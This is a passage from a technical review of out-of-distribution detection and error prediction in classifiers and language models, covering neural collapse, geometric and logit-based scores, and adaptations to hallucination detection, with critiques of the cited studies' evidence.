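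Scale helped models detect new classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, maximum softmax probability accepted 77% of the new-class images for ResNet-50 and 56% for ViT-G/14. In a comparison of 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting new classes, though the relationship weakened above about 75% accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues dispute that accuracy is a good guide to detection, based on their results from 56 versions of ResNet-50.

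Earlier training explains the largest jumps in the comparison of 54 networks, which makes them less encouraging. The best networks had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from, so the supposedly unfamiliar images weren't really new to them.

### Dogs that look like cats, and photographs with several labels

The clearest example in the paper is a ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of its own test images correctly. The Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two main directions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

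The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much information about dogs remained elsewhere in the features. The plot shows only two of the network's 512 directions, and 0.537 is the result for the distance, not for an Oracle. The example is still relevant to failures, because the network can't answer "dog" and so gets every one of these images wrong.

Logit-based scores have a different problem with photographs that show objects from several ImageNet classes. A picture of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse, and ImageNet has a class for each, but its original labels name only one. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs, and the networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar photographs. When all the familiar images were of this kind, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

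An OOD detector makes a mistake if it flags the desk image, but the flag may be sensible for predicting failures, because a network that gives similar scores to "desk" and "keyboard" could easily output the answer that the benchmark marks wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using new sentence pairs based on image captions. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs, softmax accepted 96% of the new ones. The new pairs call for the same three possible answers as the familiar ones, so here too, accepting a pair is the right decision whenever the model answers it correctly. Li and colleagues instead count the 96% acceptance rate as a failure of detection.

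### Uncertainty about the model's parameters

Some researchers think that detectors use the wrong kind of uncertainty. A network may be unsure because the picture is ambiguous, or because its training data leave open which parameters are right. If $q$ is a distribution over plausible parameters $\theta$, the total uncertainty about the label splits into two terms:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta).$$

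Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the parameters. The second, called *epistemic uncertainty*, is large when plausible parameter settings give conflicting answers. One might expect such conflicts on inputs unlike the training data, and people often look for them by training several networks and comparing their answers.

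Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the distribution $q$ would collapse onto one setting and the second term would be zero for every input, even unfamiliar ones. They tested this by training a linear output layer on ResNet-18 features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a layer with fixed parameters.

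Familiar data may never determine every parameter, contrary to the argument's assumption. If a feature is always zero in training, no amount of training data can determine its proper weight, and plausible settings will still give different predictions for an input where the feature is active. But the objection does hold in the dog example if the dogs activate the same features as the cats, because the training data then determine all the weights that matter.

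### Training on outliers

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, a method that lowers a network's confidence on added images. The network became better at detecting most datasets of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the added photographs.

The network also became less accurate at classifying ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell by over 10% under covariate shift. The covariate shift tests used corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from two other collections. Li and colleagues argue that a network trained to be unsure about a wide range of images will also be unsure about odd-looking members of its own classes. This is a serious drawback for someone who installs a detector to prevent wrong answers, because the network now gives more of them.

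Adding an explicit "none of these" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

### An oracle for wrong answers

The Oracle was trained to predict which dataset an image came from, not whether the network classified it correctly. Its AUROC therefore estimates a limit on OOD detection but not on failure prediction.

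The two limits are related. Let $u(h)$ be the chance that an input with features $h$ is unfamiliar, and let $e_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $e_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the chances that the network is wrong on familiar and unfamiliar inputs with those features. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = (1-u(h))\,e_{\text{in}}(h) + u(h)\,e_{\text{out}}(h).$$

For new classes, $e_{\text{out}}(h)$ is 1, so unfamiliarity always raises the chance of a wrong answer unless that chance is already 1. If dogs and cats have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate the wrong answers about dogs from the right ones about cats, so indistinguishable features limit failure prediction as well as out-of-distribution detection.

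Under covariate shift, indistinguishable features may be what an engineer wants. If a network gives blurred images of dogs the same features as sharp ones and classifies both correctly, there are no failures to detect. The Oracle would still be at chance, and Li and colleagues would still record the largest possible error from indistinguishable features. In the equation, $e_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $e_{\text{out}}(h)$ are equal, so $u(h)$ drops out.

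The matching oracle for failures is a probe trained to distinguish the network's right answers from its wrong ones. A researcher would train it on the features of labelled images that the network hadn't trained on, because the network gets nearly all of its training images right, and then measure the probe's AUROC on other held-out images. Comparing that AUROC with the one for maximum softmax probability on the same images would show how much information about failures the features add to the network's own confidence.

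The failure oracle must be nonlinear or receive the confidence score as an extra input. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the errors cluster around zero on both sides. A linear score can only increase from one end of the line to the other, so by symmetry its AUROC for errors is 0.5, while maximum softmax probability ranks the inputs as well as possible.

It also needs a test on sources it hasn't seen. If most unfamiliar images in its training set are failures, it could simply learn to recognise their source. A robot study, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), gives some idea of how much this can matter. The study trained a probe to predict which kind of failure a robot was heading for. On a real robot, the probe's top guess beat a simple baseline by 171% on tasks it had seen but by only 8% on new ones.

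### Has anyone run it?

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, come closest, with smaller datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small nonlinear network on its 512 features. The small network predicted whether each answer was wrong. They measured its advantage over the classifier's own confidence as the reduction in squared error,

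$$\mathrm{Adv} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-s)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\hat\ell)^2\big],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $s$ is 1 minus the top softmax probability and $\hat\ell$ is the small network's prediction. They report how this advantage changed as the classifier trained.

On CIFAR-10, the gain stayed near zero, so the features offered little beyond the confidence score. The gain was large on CIFAR-100 and larger on StanfordCars, where the classes are 196 models of car. For groups of five networks that averaged their outputs, the gain was close to zero on all three datasets.

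These results suggest that a network's features can hold information about its errors that softmax misses. But a predictor can have a lower squared error without ranking answers better by their chance of being wrong. A network that is 80% accurate and claims 99% confidence in every answer has a squared error of 0.196. A predictor that gives every answer a 20% chance of being wrong gets 0.160, yet neither can rank one answer above another. Overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because they were also large after Rabanser and Papernot rescaled the logits to correct the confidence. An AUROC would have shown whether the ranking improved.

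The null result on CIFAR-10 is also open to question. Rabanser and Papernot conclude from a predictor's failure to beat the confidence score that the ranking is nearly ideal. The predictor could also have failed because the features lack the information or because it had too few errors to learn from. A classifier that is 95% accurate gets only about 500 of 10,000 held-out images wrong.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, explain what a positive result would mean by proving, for problems with two classes, that a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate of its loss only if the model's probabilities are wrong for some group of inputs that the loss predictor can identify. For example, a model might be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but on only 70% of those about night photographs. If the features reveal which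 photographs were taken at night, a failure oracle can use them, and the model's developer could also use them to correct the probabilities directly.

Rabanser and Papernot used only familiar images in this experiment. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied errors under covariate shift on ImageNet without training an oracle on errors. They removed the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measured how far the remainder lay from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. They then combined this distance with maximum softmax probability, using a single weight tuned on ordinary ImageNet images. The table gives the average AUROC for errors on corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and photographs chosen to be difficult.

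| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax with leftover distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.4231 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8070 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.7756 | 0.8406 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, so wrong answers tended to score as more familiar than right ones. The leftover distance did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.75 on its own on this network. But adding it to softmax gained less than one point on all three networks, apparently because the two scores mostly identify the same errors.

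Those small gains are a minimum for what the features could add, since a classifier trained on the errors might find more. Shin and Kim also describe errors their method can't catch, in which a shifted image has features entirely typical of the wrong class. Nobody has yet measured what share of ImageNet errors are like this, but a failure oracle could estimate it.

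## How the shape of the representation decides which detector works

In Shin and Kim's tests, the Mahalanobis distance ranked errors fairly well on some networks but did worse than chance on ViT-B/16. The formula and the images were the same, so the difference must come from how the networks arrange their features and which images they get wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tests whether measuring how a network arranges its features can predict which detectors will work on it.

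### Neural collapse

Late in training, a classifier's features for its training images tend towards a pattern called *neural collapse*. Images of the same class get nearly identical features, close to the class average. The class averages end up equally far from the overall average and spread as widely as possible. The output layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's average. The network then picks the class whose average is nearest to the image's features.

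When $C$ class averages are spread as widely and evenly as possible, the angle between any two of them, measured from the overall average, has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. That angle is 120 degrees for three classes, 96 for ten and just over 90 for a hundred.

Real networks only approach this pattern, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use eight measurements of how close they get. One compares the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages. Another measures how well the output weights line up with the class averages. If $W$ holds the weights and $M$ the class averages (minus the overall average), the misalignment is

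$$\left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert}\right\rVert^2 = 2-2\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers. Perfect alignment gives 0, and unrelated directions give 2.

These measurements come from VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer trained first on ImageNet and then on each dataset. SuperCIFAR-100 is CIFAR-100 sorted into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

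| Training data | Spread within classes, VGG-13 | Spread within classes, transformer | Misalignment, VGG-13 | Misalignment, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

VGG-13's weights and averages point almost the same way, with $\rho$ between 0.94 and 0.98, while the transformer's $\rho$ is only 0.37 to 0.57. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the transformer keeps directions from its earlier training that the new task doesn't need, such as those that separate dogs from foxes and wolves.

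Complete collapse would be bad for failure prediction, because a wolf that the network called a husky would have exactly the same features as a real husky. But the measurements above come from training images. Earlier work that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite found that collapse often does not occur on test images, so a score could still separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Which scores win where

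Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on 40 transformers and 280 copies of VGG-13. Half the scores use the logits or probabilities, and half use the features. The networks were trained on the four datasets above, and the VGG-13 copies also differed in training method.

They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups using CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group contains house numbers and some collections of scenes, and the far group contains textures and another collection of scenes. The groups depend on the training data, so house numbers move to the far group when the network is trained on TinyImageNet.

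Within each test, they ranked the scores by AURC or AUGRC. They then averaged the ranks and looked for a top group of scores with no statistically significant differences between them. Their worked example uses six of the scores and the ordinary errors of VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, over 15 training runs:

| Score | Average rank | AUGRC in one run (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GEN (a form of entropy of the class probabilities) | 1.67 | 4.62 |
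| Learned confidence | 2.20 | 4.45 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.07 | 4.74 |
| CTM | 3.93 | 5.48 |
| fDBD | 4.60 | 5.68 |
| Energy | 5.53 | 5.81 |

GEN and learned confidence perform best here. Energy ranks last, consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that it is worse than softmax at detecting errors on familiar images.

CTM and fDBD are geometric scores. CTM is the largest cosine similarity between the features and any class's weights,

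$$\mathrm{CTM}(x) = \max_c \frac{w_c^\top h(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}.$$

fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between the predicted class and each of the others, averages these distances, and divides by the distance from the overall training average.

Across the full set of tests, the most frequent winners were:

| Inputs to catch | VGG-13 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
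| Errors on ordinary test images | GEN, softmax, learned confidence | GEN, softmax |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

NNGuide multiplies energy by a measure of similarity to the nearest training features. The residual score measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most, and ViM adds this residual to energy. Kernel reconstruction error is similar to the residual score but uses curved surfaces. pNML measures how much refitting the output layer with the new input could change the prediction.

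The first row of the table supports the ranking claim, but mainly for scores computed from the class probabilities. The other rows concern a different task, in which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, as in FD-Shifts, removed the familiar images that the network got wrong and counted every unfamiliar image as a failure. Counting unfamiliar images as failures is right for new classes, but some cases are doubtful. For example, a network trained on SuperCIFAR-100 has broad classes for vehicles, so it could reasonably call a CIFAR-10 truck a vehicle, but the test would still count this as a failure.

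### Why geometry might matter

Neural collapse may explain why CTM works well on VGG-13. If the features of familiar images lie close to their class averages, and the class weights point in the same directions as those averages, CTM is close to 1 for nearly all of these images. An unfamiliar image that falls between classes gets a lower value. On the transformer, the weights and averages point in different directions, so a familiar image can lie near its class average and still get a low CTM.

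Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also think that the length of the feature vector explains why CTM and fDBD replace the logit-based scores on far images. Suppose each class's weight vector has length 1 and there are no added constants. A familiar image has a feature vector of length 10 that points in the same direction as its class's weight vector, so its logit is 10 and its CTM is 1. An unfamiliar image has a feature vector of length 25 at 60 degrees to the nearest class's weight vector. Its logit is 12.5, which makes it look more familiar than the first image, but its CTM is only 0.5.

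This explanation is tentative. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe their geometric explanations as exploratory, and elsewhere in the paper they say that familiar images typically have *longer* features than unfamiliar ones, which would help the logit-based scores.

The change in winners is also less sharp than the table suggests. With a stricter correction for the number of comparisons, the average top group grows from 2.8 scores to 5.0, and CTM is in 10 of VGG-13's 12 top groups for near images instead of 6. When detectors are judged instead by the share of unfamiliar images they accept at a fixed threshold, feature-based scores make up 52% of the top groups for near images, 42% for mid and 61% for far, so their share is still highest for far images but doesn't rise steadily from near to far.

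The difference between VGG-13 and the transformer is also hard to attribute to collapse alone, because they differ in architecture and earlier training, and all the transformers have weak collapse. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary the degree of collapse within one architecture and see whether the winning scores change. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one study that controlled collapse during training. Stronger collapse made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but made the network generalise less well to them, which could be a bad trade for someone trying to prevent wrong answers.

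### Directions to keep and directions to remove

Li and colleagues needed unfamiliar images to find the directions that most helped the Mahalanobis distance, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose directions using only the training images. They kept only the directions in which the features varied most, then recomputed the scores. On VGG-13, this lowered the Mahalanobis distance's AUGRC (× 1,000) by 24 on average and improved it in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the distance generally still did not rank among the best detectors.

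The best way to choose the directions depended on the network. For VGG-13, using one set for all classes improved most of the geometric scores. For the transformer, using a separate set for each predicted class gave the largest gains. GradNorm, which measures how strongly an input would push the output weights to change, improved by 5.9 with separate sets.

Shin and Kim did the opposite to predict errors. They removed the directions with the most variation and kept the rest, reasoning that softmax already uses most of the class information in the removed directions. They tested this by measuring distance either to training images of the predicted class or to all training images. Using the predicted class improved the AUROC for errors by 5.6 percentage points when distance was the only score, but by about 0.2 points when distance was combined with softmax. A detector can therefore look much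 better on its own and add almost nothing to the confidence score a developer already has.

The part of the representation left after removing the main directions also predicts errors better in some networks than in others. Its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.57 on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, well below the roughly 0.75 on ImageNet transformers. This fits the success of residual scores on Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's transformers, though Shin and Kim studied errors and didn't measure neural collapse.

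Under shift, combining the leftover distance with softmax did at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests, measured by AURC adjusted for the network's accuracy. The gains were largest where softmax was weakest. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. On ordinary ImageNet images, softmax detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878 on the first version and 0.865 on the second. Adding the distance improved the AUROC under shift by 0.08 points on the first and 0.42 on the second. These results support the ranking claim for errors. They also support the information claim, because the features contain information about the errors that is missing from the top probability.

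### Choosing a detector from geometry alone

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether the 22 detector scores rank similarly by performance in network configurations with similar geometry. For each pair of configurations, they measured the difference in geometry and the difference in rankings. The correlation between these two differences was 0.70 for transformers and ranged from 0.37 to 0.63 across VGG-13's three training methods. Shuffling the data showed that correlations this large would rarely arise by chance ($p \le 0.002$).

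More accurate networks might have both stronger collapse and a different best detector, which would produce a correlation even if geometry had no effect. The correlations were still significant, at 0.32 to 0.59, after Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for performance on familiar images. Three of the four remained significant when they also controlled for the training dataset.

They then tried to choose detectors for new networks. For each score, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the eight geometric measurements whether that score would be among the winners. They trained these classifiers on VGG-13 networks, whose winners they knew from tests on unfamiliar images. They then applied the classifiers to 56 copies of ResNet-18, without using any unfamiliar images for those networks, and got a shortlist of about eight scores for each one.

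They judged the shortlist by its *regret*, the difference in AUGRC between the best score on the list and the best of all 22. The table compares the shortlist with always using CTM, the strongest single choice, and with random shortlists of the same size. All figures are multiplied by 1,000.

| Unfamiliar images | Geometry shortlist | Always CTM | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
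| Mid | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

Using geometry to choose a shortlist cut regret relative to CTM by 55% for near images, 75% for mid and 80% for far. This comparison favours the shortlist, because regret counts only the best of its eight scores, and a developer wouldn't know which one that was. Even a random shortlist beats CTM by this measure. Compared with random shortlists, the reductions are smaller, at 36%, 36% and 65%.

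The method worked only between similar convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the method. It also failed on far out-of-distribution images for classifiers built on networks trained without labels. Adding transformers to the training examples didn't help with other transformers.

Even where the method works, it doesn't directly support any of the three claims. The eight measurements describe a whole network and are the same for every input, so they can't rank one answer above another. They can help a developer choose a score, but that score still has to rank the errors.

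### What earlier layers add

Neural collapse concerns the last layer, but a detector can read any layer. Lee and colleagues already combined several in 2018.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) studies seven types of pretrained image model, including CLIP. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a text for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog". Applying softmax to the similarities gives a probability for each class, and the detector uses the highest one as its score. The paper also computes the same kind of score at earlier layers by passing their activations through the model's existing final step.

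A single earlier layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging scores from several layers helped CLIP most, and using three to six layers usually gave the best results. Averaging made little difference for transformers trained on labelled images. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that CLIP's layers had more varied activations but often gave the same prediction, so an average could add information without adding many conflicting predictions.

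They chose the layers without using unfamiliar images. For each combination of layers, they computed the average scores of unlabelled familiar images, then picked the combination whose scores were most concentrated. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet images.

| Model and method | iNaturalist | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
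|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, last layer | 34% | 41% | 47% | 61% | 46% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, several layers | 12% | 29% | 36% | 39% | 29% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, last layer | 31% | 37% | 44% | 57% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, several layers | 16% | 46% | 36% | 26% | 31% |

The gains are large, but the SUN result for ViT-B/16 got worse. The selection rule can't guarantee an improvement, because scores for familiar images can be concentrated and still overlap with those for unfamiliar ones. For example, a score that gave every image the same value would satisfy the rule perfectly but be useless. The best combinations of layers also differed between familiar datasets, so a developer can't just copy the layers that worked on ImageNet.

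The labels in these tests record which dataset each image came from, as they do in Lee and colleagues' test with house numbers. The results therefore support the information claim for unfamiliarity but not for errors.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier layers to detect errors as well as unfamiliar and adversarial images. At each chosen layer, the method compresses the activations, assigns them to clusters learned from the training data, and estimates class probabilities from how often each cluster occurs with each class. It then scores the prediction by comparing these estimates with the usual pattern for the predicted class. For example, a prediction of "husky" gets a low score if the network's middle layers produce a pattern unusual for huskies.

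Capelli and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing ones on VGG16 and ViT-B/16. Their results for errors support the ranking claim on those two networks but don't show that the unusual pattern causes the wrong answer.

### A detector trained on the network's errors

A more direct approach is to train a detector on examples of right and wrong answers. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) did this for a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The idea is that activations change less smoothly from layer to layer when the network makes a mistake.

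The detector treats the activations at five points in the network as signals. At each point, it computes 112 numbers from a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of different frequencies; wavelets, which capture patterns at different scales; and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network processes the five sets of numbers in order and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong.

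Arunan J trained the detector first on ordinary errors, then added rotated, shifted and noisy images, then adversarial ones, and finally mixed all of them. The test used only ordinary CIFAR-10 errors. Over three training runs, the detector's AUROC was 0.909, 0.500 (no better than chance) and 0.962, an average of 0.79.

The comparison with other scores is probably flawed. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.505, while Hendrycks and Gimpel got 0.93 with it on CIFAR-10 errors and Zhu and colleagues got 0.90. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.327. Flipping its sign would raise that to 0.673, the best of the seven baselines. Arunan J attributes the low figures to the difficulty of finding errors among familiar images, but that doesn't explain why softmax did so much better in earlier tests of the same kind.

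The detector's results may be too high. Arunan J took both the training errors and the test errors from the validation set and describes no split between them. If the same images appear in both, the detector could do well by memorising which ones the network gets wrong. It would need a test on separate images before its results could be good evidence for the ranking claim or for the claim about information in earlier layers.

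The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weak too. The change in frequencies between layers averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the reported effect size of 0.16 gives this measure alone an AUROC of roughly 0.55. Removing the Fourier transform from the detector raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. Arunan J didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the causal claim is untested.

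The detector also did no better than chance on ResNet-18, a smaller network (AUROC 0.519). The test included only ordinary errors, a kind of failure the detector had been trained on, so how well it would catch a new kind is unknown. Leaving adversarial images out of training and then measuring the AUROC on them alone would test this. The robot study gives reason to expect a large drop, since its probe lost most of its advantage on new tasks.

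## Image-detector scores applied to wrong answers by language models

A photograph of a dog is clearly unfamiliar to a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Text that is unfamiliar to a large language model is much harder to find, because the model has trained on much of the internet. Researchers have still used scores designed for image detectors to find language models' wrong answers, with moderate success. But the scores that work best either measure something other than unfamiliarity or rely on examples already marked as right or wrong.

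### What counts as unfamiliar text?

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, define a text $x$ as OOD if its density under the training source, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, is below some threshold. This works for a small model trained on one newspaper's articles. For large language models, they point out that companies often keep the training data secret, and the data cover so much that it is hard to find anything outside them. These models are also trained in several phases, so it isn't clear which phase's data should define $p_{\text{in}}$. Medieval recipes, for example, might be common in the web pages used first and absent from the conversations used later. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text as blurry for the same reason.

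Having all the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can do badly on some of the material it trained on, as Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. For example, a misconception repeated on thousands of web pages is very familiar text, but a model that repeats it is still wrong.

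### Each word as a classification

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a feature vector $z$, and its output layer gives every token $c$ in the vocabulary a logit, $w_c^\top z + b_c$. An image classifier computes a logit for each class in the same way, but a language model's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens.

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use this similarity to adapt two image detectors. They are a different team from the one that proposed the energy score. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so their task is failure prediction.

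Their first score, NCI, measures how closely the features point towards the weight vector of the top token $\hat c$:

$$s_{\text{NCI}}(z) = \frac{w_{\hat c}^\top (z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature vector of the training data. It is similar to CTM, but a longer weight vector gives a higher score. The second is a version of fDBD, the distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. It uses only the set $K$ of the $k$ tokens with the next-highest logits:

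$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c \in K} \frac{(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c}-b_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\;\lVert z-\mu\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the top token's logit and token $c$'s. Dividing it by $\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert$ gives the distance the features would have to move for the two logits to be equal. Most of the vocabulary is left out because a rare symbol is always far from being the top token in the middle of an English sentence, so its distance is uninformative.

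Suppose there are only two tokens, with weight vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, no constants and $\mu = 0$:

| Features | Logits | Top probability | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| (4, 3) | 8, 6 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| (8, 6) | 16, 12 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

Both scores depend only on the direction of the features and are highest when the features point straight at one token. Doubling the length of the features raises the top probability from 0.88 to 0.98 but leaves both scores unchanged.

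To score a whole answer, Liu and colleagues average the values over all its tokens. A low average makes the answer suspect.

### How well the scores find wrong answers

The main test used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model wrote its reasoning and then gave the letter of its answer. The baseline was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens in the answer. Perplexity is low when the model gave a high probability to each token it wrote.

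On the 1,221 questions, the AUROC for wrong answers was 0.632 for perplexity, 0.661 for NCI and 0.692 for fDBD with $k = 1{,}000$. Liu and colleagues also tested two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA, and larger models from the Qwen family:

| Model | Test | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CommonsenseQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
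| | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Qwen-3-32B | CommonsenseQA | 0.584 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| | GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| | AQuA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.654 |

fDBD beat perplexity in every row, and NCI did in all but one. The advantage also held when Llama picked its tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the top one. Both scores need only one answer and no extra training. They mostly did better than methods that sample several answers and compare them, perhaps because there are many valid ways to reason towards the same result.

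This supports the ranking claim well, although the scores are far from reliable. Some of the margins are also uncertain, because AQuA has only 254 questions and the standard error of each AUROC on it is about 0.03 or more.

The comparison with maximum softmax probability is less convincing. On CommonsenseQA with Llama, softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.660, practically the same as NCI. On several Qwen models its AUROC was exactly 0.5000, as happens when every answer gets the same score. Rounding could be the cause, as it was for the vision transformer in FD-Shifts. If so, these results are weak evidence of how well softmax probability works.

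### Unfamiliar or undecided?

Both formulas contain $\mu$, the average features of the training data, which is the only place where a comparison with familiar data enters directly. Nobody outside the company that trained a model can usually measure this average, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a point computed from the output layer. They choose the feature vector at which the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible:

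$$\hat z = -(W^\top P W)^{\dagger}\, W^\top P\, b.$$

Here $W$ contains the weight vectors, $b$ contains the constants, $P$ subtracts the average over the vocabulary and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. Llama-3.2-3B's output layer has no constants, so $b = 0$ and $\hat z = 0$ whatever text the model was trained on.

With the average feature set to zero, NCI's AUROC was 0.661. It fell to 0.628, slightly below perplexity's, when the average was measured from CommonsenseQA's training questions.

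Setting $\mu$ and the constants to zero also makes it easier to see what the scores measure. NCI becomes the top logit divided by the length of the features. In fDBD, the numerator for each alternative is the difference between two logits, which equals

$$\log \frac{p_{\hat c}}{p_c},$$

the log of how many times more probable the top token is than the alternative. So fDBD measures how decided the model is between its top token and the others, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors. Most of its success comes from a single alternative. With $k = 1$, which uses only the runner-up, the AUROC on CommonsenseQA was already 0.686.

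Liu and colleagues instead argue that OOD detection and hallucination detection both amount to measuring a model's uncertainty, and that the output weights reflect the training data because the model learned them together with the features. If neural collapse held, the features of familiar text would point towards the weight vectors, and those of unfamiliar text might point between them. Zero could then be a reasonable substitute for the training average, and NCI would still partly reflect how unfamiliar a text is.

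That is possible, but neural collapse is a weak basis for it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that weights and class averages were only loosely aligned in image transformers. In language, the same opening words can also have many correct continuations, so the features can't always point towards just one.

The analogy with new classes is also weaker than it seems because a language model, unlike an image classifier shown a new class, can always write the correct letter. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the options include a bank, a department store and a mall. Everything in this question is familiar. A model that gives similar probabilities to the bank and the department store may well pick the wrong one, and fDBD would be low because the probabilities are close.

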